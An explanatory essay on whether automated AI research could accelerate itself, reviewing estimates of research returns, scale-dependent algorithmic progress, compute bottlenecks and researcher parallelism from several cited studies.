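In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data. They propose three kinds of experiment.

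The first would measure how much software progress comes from better training data, by changing the data and the algorithms separately. If data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would think self-sustaining acceleration less likely. But they add that this result wouldn't rule it out, because AI systems could improve data too, for example by filtering it or by designing new problems for models to practise on.

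The second would give researchers different computing budgets at random and compare how much they improved the software. Random assignment would address the problem of cause and effect, since teams with large budgets would be no more promising on average than the rest. Suppose half the teams got ten times as much computing power as the rest. If they progressed twice as fast, a 1% increase in compute would speed up research by about 0.3%. If they progressed no faster, a fixed stock of computers would be much less of an obstacle to automated research.

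This experiment alone wouldn't be enough to estimate r, because r also depends on how quickly further gains get harder. The teams would have to continue until efficiency had doubled at least once, or start from versions of the software with different levels of efficiency. The organisers would also need to vary the number of researchers in each team.

The third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, researchers can make progress with experiments that use little compute.

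Ho and Whitfill don't estimate the cost, but the NanoGPT contest allows a rough calculation. At METR's estimate of 16 hours of work for each 1% gain and $150 an hour, doubling the speed of training would take about $170,000 of labour. Forty teams would cost nearly $7 million, plus computing power. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the results would apply to a model far smaller than the ones it sells. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few companies can pay for the training runs needed to test ideas at the largest scale. They also warn that experimenters could interpret good data with a bad model.

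One reader objected that existing machine-learning research probably already covers most of the useful data, and that it would be better to study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for many examples. That would help us predict when AI could take over the research, but not whether progress would then accelerate, which r is used to estimate.

### What researchers have tried since

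Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave human AI researchers randomly assigned budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* made some progress on the third proposal by retraining older and newer designs at several sizes, but it extrapolated the results to a scale that uses about 100,000 times more computing power than its largest runs.

METR's study of the NanoGPT training contest is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how research gets harder. The contest holds the hardware and the target fixed, so faster training can come only from better software. METR asked two leading contributors how long they had spent on six records, and used a language model to estimate the time spent on the rest. The effort needed for each 1% gain stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this implies a β of about 0 and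 a very large r.

METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the data are too rough to support it even over this one. A β of 0.2, the value for computer chips, would have raised the effort per gain by only 15% as speed doubled. The language model's estimates were only weakly related to the contributors' own and were 37% lower in total. One contributor also spent around 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, equal to almost a third of the 1,650 hours METR estimated for the entire contest, and METR didn't assign those hours to any record.

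METR also had six AI models work on the same problem, spending up to $10,000 on a single run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. These runs show how an agent's results improve as it spends more, but METR didn't vary labour and computing power separately. METR also tried to measure β by starting from older software, but the models' training data included later solutions, which contaminated the runs. METR says an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but difficult to organise.

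Experiments on AI agents would be easier than experiments on people, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest them as a cheaper substitute. *TasteVal* (2026) gives an AI agent 40 hours on a single chip to get the best result it can, but the budget is the same in every run, so the test can't measure the return to computing power. *RSIGym* (2026) lets experimenters change the budget while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed, and it counts everything an agent does against that budget, including generating data, training models and evaluating them. Agents may respond to a larger budget differently from people, since METR finds that their returns currently diminish faster. But they are the right subjects for studying what happens once AI does the research, provided that experimenters repeat the tests as the agents improve.

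## Does algorithmic progress depend on larger training runs?

Some improvements to AI software save the same share of computing power in every training run. Others are scale-dependent, saving a larger share as training runs get larger. This matters for r because training compute has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so part of developers' efficiency gains may have come from buying more computers. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of computers would not get that part of the gains.

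### Two curves that diverge

The best-documented case is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language models until about 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries a summary of it forward. A Transformer compares the words in a passage with each other directly. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and found that each followed a scaling law:

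loss = 1.9 + a/C^x

Here C is training compute, a is a constant, and 1.9 is roughly the lowest loss that any model could reach on their text. The exponent x was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so extra compute helps the Transformer more. An LSTM needs several times as much compute to match a Transformer's loss. Setting the two losses equal shows that this multiple grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore raises the multiple about 2.4-fold.

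The table shows the gap that the fitted curves imply, with compute counted in arithmetic operations.

| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 times as much |
| 10^17 | 37 times |
| 10^19 | 220 times |
| 10^21 | 1,300 times |
| 10^23 | 7,900 times |

The largest runs in the experiment used around 10^17 operations, so the last three rows are extrapolations. If they are right, a developer that adopted Transformers at 10^19 operations and then scaled up to 10^23 would have increased its advantage over LSTMs 36-fold without any new ideas. With a fixed stock of computers, the advantage would have stayed at 220-fold.

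The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that differ only in training compute. Their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise when compared with slightly simpler Transformers.

### Accounting for the gains of 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred from published results. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For each swap they tried several learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

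Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved efficiency 1.17-fold, and a newer way of encoding the positions of words improved it 1.44-fold. Changing how the learning rate falls during training improved it by less than 5%. The largest gains, each a little under twofold, came from a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and from rescaling the numbers inside the network earlier in each layer.

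These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes gives a 3.4-fold improvement, but reversing all four in one Transformer made it only 1.3 times less efficient. Testing one component at a time can therefore exaggerate progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

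Even switching from an LSTM to a fully modern Transformer gained only about sixfold at this scale, though the gain was 26-fold when the target was a lower loss, which takes a larger training run to reach. The older and newer Transformers, by contrast, had almost the same exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so the changes between them help about as much in small runs as in large ones.

The other strongly scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers split compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that they should increase training data as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this change instead of measuring it. Their formula gives a gain of 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.4-fold at 10^22 and about ninefold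 at 2 × 10^23, the scale they use for 2025.

Together, the experiments, calculations and published results account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 2,700-fold of it, or 89% in log units. The remaining 2.6-fold or so is roughly the 1.3-fold gain from the four later changes to the Transformer multiplied by a twofold gain from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. This total is about a third of 22,000-fold, and the difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into units, or many small innovations that nobody tested.

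The twofold figure for mixture of experts comes from other papers and may vary with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by James Tillman, cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Their estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute. If that is right, the part of the 6,930-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale could be as little as 1.3-fold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes similar experiments, which left out full mixture-of-experts models because there wasn't enough computing power to test them.

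A technique that helps small training runs can also hurt sufficiently large ones. Tillman describes evidence that filtering out poor training data has this effect.

### From small models to the largest ones

The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large error when the curve is extrapolated to the scale of leading models. An appendix tests this, starting from a total gain of 3,360-fold, about half the headline figure. Making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the losses at 10^16 operations as measured, produces estimates from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

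The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because developers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change how it varies with scale. They cite an older optimiser that researchers had long thought far inferior for training Transformers, until a study using very small batches of data found almost no difference. But they also cite work on speech models in which Transformers again improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

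The experiments didn't vary the training data or cover post-training, where Tillman suspects that gains depend on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. So 89% is a share of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, not of all progress in AI software. It is more certain that the gap widens than how large it will eventually become, because the widening was already visible within the experiments.

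### What remains at a fixed scale

Tillman uses the paper's results to estimate how fast efficiency would have grown if training runs had stopped growing. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency at the scale of leading models rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With training runs held at 10^18 operations, the gain was 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months.

The same research would then have produced about half as many doublings, roughly halving r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to roughly 0.96, just below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden make a similar adjustment, a factor of 9/16, for no longer having ever-larger computers. But nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so the slower rate depends on whether researchers find something comparable again.

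The lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates (an r of 0.10) goes too far by leaving out scale-dependent improvements altogether. At 10^18 operations, an LSTM would need about 90 times as much compute as a Transformer, and developers would keep the Transformer's advantage even if their training runs never grew again.

Estimates from benchmarks have a similar weakness. Ho, Denain and colleagues got their figure of sixfold a year by assuming that better software raises capability by the same amount at every level of training compute. They note that software might instead make capability rise faster with compute, in which case progress would be slower in small runs than in large ones. They left a direct test to future work.

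### When compute sets the limit

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme form of scale dependence in an appendix. Most models of AI progress make capability depend on algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T). In the extreme version,

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If both are 10, capability is 100. If researchers raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, capability remains 100. If A and T both rise to 20, capability rises to 400.

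Someone who assumed the usual model would estimate A by dividing capability by T. As long as researchers kept A at or above T, this estimate would equal T, so software would appear to improve exactly as fast as training compute grew. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and research input threefold, the measured r would be about 1.4, even though further research would achieve nothing with a fixed stock of computers.

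Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might focus on getting more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this "directed technical change".

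Some evidence suggests that small runs can keep improving. In the extreme model, the compute needed to match an old system eventually reaches a minimum, however good the algorithms get, whereas the amount of training needed to match GPT-2 had fallen 700-fold after seven years and was still falling. However, training compute also grew rapidly over those years, and methods developed for large models may have helped with small ones. We therefore can't infer how much researchers would find if every laboratory's training runs stopped growing.

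### How often laboratories measure progress

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that scale dependence inflates r but argues that the effect is probably small. The size of the error depends on how much training runs grow between measurements of progress, and Davidson guesses that AI companies measure every few months.

Davidson illustrates the error with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. To predict progress on fixed hardware, it should instead train a model with its 2026 methods and 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the relevant gain is 2.5-fold.

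In log units, 2.5-fold is 24% less progress than 3.3-fold, which would be enough to lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

A longer example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose training compute triples every year for five years. At the start, the company adopts a method that doubles efficiency at the original scale, and each tripling of training compute multiplies that gain by another 1.5. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale at about the same rate. The company discovers nothing else. Suppose also that r is 0.8 when progress is measured at the original scale.

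| How the company measures its progress | Total gain over five years | r |
|---|---|---|
| At the original scale | 2-fold | 0.8 |
| Every three months, against the methods of three months earlier | 2.2-fold | 0.9 |
| Every year, against the previous year's methods | 3-fold | 1.3 |
| Once, after five years, against the original methods | 15-fold | 3.1 |

When companies measure progress often, a new method soon becomes the baseline for later comparisons, so its growing advantage over the old method no longer counts as progress. The example supports Davidson's argument if companies measure every three months, but if they measure once a year, the error is large enough to put the estimate of r on the wrong side of the threshold.

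The argument also concerns companies' internal figures, such as the rumoured gains of tenfold a year, and outsiders don't know how companies calculate those. Most published estimates of r use data spanning many years. For instance, the study behind the 8.4-month halving time for text prediction covers models from 2012 to 2023, so it is closer to the last row of the table than to the second.

Frequent measurement would also miss any effect of larger training runs on how often researchers find new methods. Tillman argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as compute grows, because their advantage becomes too large to overlook. Suppose a company finds one good method a year, but only because its training runs keep getting larger. Each method might help even at the previous year's scale, so Davidson's correction would hardly change r. But without more compute, the discoveries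 could still stop after a few years.

Tillman adds that the same reasoning could make acceleration more likely. If each new scale makes some previously useless methods useful, AI systems that took over research after a large build-up of computing power might find many unexplored methods. Past progress at smaller scales would then be a poor guide to what those systems could achieve.

### The data that would decide

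In Tadepalli's analysis, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether automated research would accelerate, more than any other parameter. AI companies could reduce that uncertainty by testing each year's methods at the previous year's scale and publishing how much compute the older methods would need to match them. Davidson asks for this comparison, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales. If the gain is almost as large at the previous year's scale as at the current one, estimates based on yearly measurements need little correction.

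It is harder to find out whether researchers would run out of discoveries if training runs stopped growing. A company could limit some of its research teams to training runs of a fixed size for a year or two and record whether their rate of improvement fell. The teams would also have to avoid using ideas from colleagues working with larger runs.

Companies have recently begun to publish their pretraining losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's record, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But loss falls both when training runs grow and when methods improve, so separating the two effects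 requires knowing the training compute behind each model. Separating new discoveries from older methods that help more at larger scales would also require scaling curves for the older methods.

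## Can research labour replace computing power for experiments?

Most estimates of r come from periods when researchers and computing power increased together, so they may overstate what extra labour could achieve on its own. Ho and Whitfill correct for this by multiplying r by labour's weight in research, about one third, which assumes that the weight stays the same however much labour there is. The weight might be lower in a laboratory with a million AI researchers and today's chips, because most of the researchers could be waiting for experimental results.

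Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out this objection and argues against it. Informally, the objection is that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and can improve the design of those experiments only up to a point. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find while the computing power for testing them stays the same.

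### A formula with a ceiling

Economists measure how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per worker. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula assumes that σ never changes:

R = [s · L^p + (1 − s) · E^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

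L is labour and E is experimental compute, both measured relative to today's levels, and s is labour's weight today. When σ is above 1, the substitution exponent p is positive and labour and compute are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^s · E^(1−s), the form Ho and Whitfill assume in their correction.

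Davidson works through a case in which p is −0.2 (a σ of 0.83) and the two inputs have equal weight. With compute fixed at today's level,

R = [0.5 · L^(−0.2) + 0.5]^(−5)

Ten times as much labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero and the speed-up approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times, which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers couldn't exceed. Davidson treats R as the pace of progress, but in Jones's law the pace depends on R^λ, so with a λ of 0.5 the maximum speed-up would be less than sixfold.

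The ceiling depends heavily on σ and on labour's weight.

| σ | p | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, labour's weight one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | no limit | no limit |

Complementarity also matters long before research reaches the ceiling, because each extra 1% of labour adds less and less. With compute fixed, progress accelerates only if r times labour's current elasticity is above 1. Davidson and Houlden imagine a 900-fold increase in labour at full automation. If p is −0.2 and the weights start out equal, that increase would cut labour's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2, so r would have to exceed about 5 instead of 2.

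Davidson thinks p is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that its exact value matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The second claim is reasonable for the initial speed-up, which would be 10-fold at one end of the range and 30-fold at the other, but it understates how much p affects whether progress then keeps accelerating.

### Evidence from AI companies

Most estimates of σ come from other industries or measure something else. Tadepalli, for example, uses a σ of 0.61 to describe how easily one research task can replace another. That model leaves out experimental compute, although Tadepalli calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

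Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the right quantity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They combine Jones's law with the CES formula and assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, while all computing power stays fixed. Better software then increases labour but not experimental compute. The condition for accelerating progress depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the simplest model.
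- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that percentage gains get easier as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is implausible because it would make progress accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimise their costs, the CES formula implies that

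log(research compute per worker) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental cost of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how many calculations the chips perform. They also allowed for permanent differences between companies.

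This version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per worker. They spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute as it got cheaper, as companies do when compute and labour are substitutes.

But researchers may need larger experiments as the leading models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes four times as big, an experiment that uses 1% as much compute as that run costs twice as much. For the companies in the study, experiments near the frontier scale therefore became more expensive even as compute became cheaper.

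The second version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is not significantly different from zero. If σ were zero, researchers and experiments would be useful only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
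|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently moves the raw-compute estimate from above 1 to about one standard error below 1.

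### Which version to believe

One reason to doubt the raw-compute version is that its estimate falls from 2.58 to about zero when the regression also includes training compute. If that version were correct, the estimate shouldn't change much. The drop suggests that the raw-compute version leaves out something important, but not that the frontier-scale version is correct.

The frontier-scale estimate uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio of research compute to training compute, so the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes in their data, and the estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed.

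Davidson objects that if frontier-scale experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of frontier-scale experiments the world could run fell, but software progress did not slow.

Both versions also assume that companies can adjust their staff and computing power freely. A company that couldn't hire or buy chips fast enough would be using a different mix of the two from the one it wanted. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say it's unclear whether larger training runs require more experimental compute, the point on which the two versions differ.

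### Research laboratories and factories

There is no reliable estimate for AI, so sceptics have used estimates from other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a σ of 0.7 for US manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold if research labour and computing power are weighted equally. According to Davidson, economic estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between twofold and 100-fold.

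Davidson argues that these numbers may not apply to AI research, partly because they typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automated research could increase it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

Most of these estimates also cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. One explanation, from a 2003 paper by Jones, is that companies need time to find production methods that suit a new mixture of inputs. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce won't have enough machines, but over several years it can redesign its production line. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they would need experiments to learn which new methods worked.

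Davidson also considers a maximum speed-up of less than 10 implausible, because abundant labour could improve every part of the research process. AI researchers could choose better ideas, stop unpromising experiments early and make every piece of code more efficient. The estimate that p lies between −0.2 and 0 rests mainly on this judgement about the maximum rather than on data. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower maximum.

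Researchers could also use smaller experiments in place of large ones. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for acceleration. Researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and some improvements are hard to detect at small scale because their benefits grow with the size of the training run.

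Some ways of improving AI, such as building better tools around a finished model, may need few large experiments. Davidson argues that researchers would concentrate on whichever approach depended least on compute, so a compute bottleneck would stop progress only if it affected every approach. Even so, Davidson put the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10–40%.

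### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The most important reply to the bottleneck argument is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of computing power. Davidson argues that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Davidson later made the same point in response to Whitfill and Wu's model, and they agreed it changes their conditions.

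Doubling both inputs doubles R in the CES formula, whatever the value of σ. If both grow at the same rate, labour no longer outgrows the supply of experiments, so the ceiling disappears and the threshold for r returns to 1.

However, experiments might benefit less than labour does. Suppose that each 1% gain in the efficiency of AI labour allows k% more experiments. The table shows the long-run condition for acceleration, assuming that β is positive and that labour's weight is one third when σ is 1.

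| σ | Experiments get no cheaper (k = 0) | They get cheaper half as fast (k = 0.5) | They get cheaper just as fast (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | impossible | r above 2 | r above 1 |
| 1 | r above 3 | r above 1.5 | r above 1 |
| Above 1 | r above 1 | r above 1 | r above 1 |

These thresholds apply only if r comes from a measure of research input that includes the extra experiments better software allows on the same chips. If better software will help automated researchers run more experiments, it has presumably helped human researchers do the same. In that case, measuring research input by the physical supply of chips understates its past growth and overstates r.

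Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give an r of 0.96 when only physical compute counts. If k was 1, experiments grew by 2.4 log units a year, 1.3 from additional compute and 1.1 from better software. With the same weights and staff growth as before, research input then grew by 1.88 log units a year, and r falls to 0.58 (1.1 ÷ 1.88).

So this reply is a good answer to the claim that progress would hit a ceiling, but it doesn't make the threshold easier to pass. When σ is 1, the two ways of counting always lead to the same conclusion. Here, r falls short under both, at 0.58 against a threshold of 1 and 0.96 against a threshold of 3.

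The reply that more efficient software allows more experiments fails if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the best models. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient and a company uses the gain to train a model with twice the effective compute. An experiment at 1% of the new model's scale takes as much physical compute as one at 1% of the old model's scale did, so the company can't run any more of them. It could instead use the gain to train models of the same ability with less compute, but then it would give up some of the improvement in its AI researchers' ability.

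The computing power needed for labour and for experiments may also fall at different rates, because AI researchers run on finished models while many experiments involve training new ones. If σ is below 1 and efficiency in running models and efficiency in training them have separate returns parameters, both parameters have to be above 1 for automated research to speed itself up. Otherwise, the input that improves more slowly eventually holds back the other.

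### Hardware and software at similar rates

Some researchers see the similar rates of improvement in hardware and software as evidence that research labour and computing power are complements. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in training compute and about threefold a year in pretraining efficiency, or roughly 1.5 and 1.1 natural-log units. If a shortage of experiments limits research, software can improve only as fast as computing power allows, so we would expect the two rates to be linked.

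But hardware and software could improve together even if labour could easily replace experiments, because investment in AI pays for both chips and researchers. Larger training runs also make some software improvements more valuable, which raises measured software progress when hardware grows. The SAT solver example is not independent evidence, because Erdil and colleagues assumed that software had improved at the same rate as hardware.

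Complementarity alone wouldn't make the rates match, either. If σ is well below 1, research grows at the rate of its slower-growing input, and software grows at r times that rate. At OpenAI, staff grew more slowly than compute, so software progress should have followed staff growth more closely than hardware growth. The argument works better if the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments, but their number seems to have stayed level or fallen while hardware grew quickly.

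A more informative test would be a period in which labour and computing power grew at very different rates. Such a period may have begun at OpenAI, where the share of research compute used for coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, much faster than any company can expand its supply of chips. If those agents do useful research and software progress still does not speed up, a shortage of experiments would be one of the most likely reasons.

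## How much do more researchers add, and how much do better ones?

A laboratory that automated its research might suddenly have hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, but much of their work would overlap. They might also be better or worse at research than the people they replaced. In Jones's law, the parallelism parameter, λ, accounts for overlap, but a better researcher simply counts as some number of weaker ones.

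### Duplicated work

Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas, and each researcher tests one at random without knowing what the others have chosen. A group of 100 researchers will test only about 63 different ideas, because some will pick the same one. Doubling the group to 200 raises the number to about 87, an increase of 37%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45.

Under Jones's law, n times as many researchers make progress n^λ times as fast. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace and 100 times as many to increase it tenfold.

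The law assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are, but in this example λ falls as researchers are added. Going from 10 researchers to 20 almost doubles the number of ideas tested (a λ of 0.93), while going from 200 to 400 adds only 13% (a λ of 0.18). A value of λ that fits human teams could therefore be too high for a much larger AI workforce. AI researchers might share results more quickly than people do, which would reduce duplication, but copies of the same model might keep producing the same ideas.

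Published values of λ vary widely, partly because most data don't allow separate estimates of λ and the difficulty parameter, β. Bloom and colleagues assume λ is 1. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will then be, uses about 0.5 for programming work. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland assume that duplication gets worse as a company grows. The table shows what each value would mean for a laboratory with 30 times as many researchers, if nothing else limited its progress.

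| Source | λ | Basis | Pace with 30 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | Assumption | 30 times |
| Erdil and colleagues, US economy | 1.33 | Fitted to annual data, with a standard error of 0.82 | 92 times |
| Erdil and colleagues, four software fields | 1.26–2.14 | One growth rate per field and a prior assumption | 73–1,450 times |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.39 | Fitted to frequent data | 3.8 times |
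| Davidson and Houlden | 0.6 | Assumption | 7.7 times |
| AI Futures Project | 0.5 | Assumption, for programming only | 5.5 times |
| Greenblatt and Lifland, 800 to 4,000 staff | 0.7 | Assumption | 11 times |
| Greenblatt and Lifland, 4,000 to 200,000 staff | 0.3 | Assumption | 2.8 times |

A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. That may happen in a very small field, but it is hard to believe in a field of thousands. The chess estimate has the best data, although it counts tests of proposed changes instead of researchers. It is also close to the values that forecasters have chosen for AI.

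### How far and how fast

Knowing r isn't enough to predict what happens when a laboratory's workforce suddenly grows. Suppose r is 1.2, software efficiency has been doubling every year, and the workforce grows to 100 times its size, with new researchers as good as the existing ones, and then stays that size. Progress speeds up at once, then slows as ideas get harder to find, until it returns to its old pace. By then, efficiency has doubled about eight times (r × log₂(100)), whatever the value of λ.

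However, λ determines how long those eight doublings take:

- If λ is 1, progress is 100 times faster at first. The first doubling takes about five days, and all eight take 1.7 years.
- If λ is 0.5, progress is 10 times faster at first. The first doubling takes about six weeks, and all eight take 3.1 years.

A lower λ makes the initial jump smaller, but for the same r it also means a lower β, so the extra speed fades more slowly. Two forecasters could agree on r and still disagree about whether progress would speed up dramatically in the first month of automation.

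### More copies or faster ones

Running AI researchers faster has a different effect from running more of them. If thinking and experiments both happened twice as fast, a laboratory would do exactly what it would have done anyway, in half the time. There would be no extra duplication. Leaving aside the computing power needed for experiments, we can write this as

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · N^λ · S

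where N is the number of AI researchers and S is their speed. If a laboratory uses all its efficiency gains to run more copies, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, which is the usual condition that r is above 1. If it uses them all to run the same number of copies faster, progress accelerates when β is below 1, or equivalently when r is above λ. With a λ of 0.6, an r of only 0.7 would be enough.

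Experiments don't speed up just because researchers think faster, so Davidson and Houlden expect only a 5.5-fold gain from thinking 30 times faster. That is about twice the gain they expect from 30 times as many researchers. With their λ of 0.6, doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as 3.2 times as many researchers.

A single copy can also run only so fast, so a laboratory can't turn all its efficiency gains into speed. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine AI researchers that are 50 times as fast as people, but a factor of three comes from working around the clock rather than from thinking faster.

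### When more copies don't help

Extra copies and extra speed are of little use if an AI system can't do part of the research at all. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could replace a leading researcher. This objection leads to a model in which research consists of many different tasks, where AI can do some of them and people have to do the rest.

The tasks that people still do limit how much research the laboratory can produce. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even an unlimited number of copies can raise research output by at most

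(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times, compared with the human researchers working alone. Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. With half the tasks automated, the maximum is about sixfold. With 90% automated, it is about 370-fold. At the lower level of automation, the laboratory would soon gain more from a better model than from another million copies of the one it had.

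More capable AI alone wouldn't be enough either. If AI could do more kinds of task but the laboratory couldn't run more AI labour, the same computing power would have to be spread over more tasks. In this model, progress therefore accelerates only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

To estimate how fast capability improves, Tadepalli assumes that longer tasks are harder and looks at how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. Each doubling of AI's time horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that people still do. The estimated r for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency value was lower in 80% of simulations, so a shortage of AI labour looks more likely to prevent acceleration than a shortage of tasks that AI can do.

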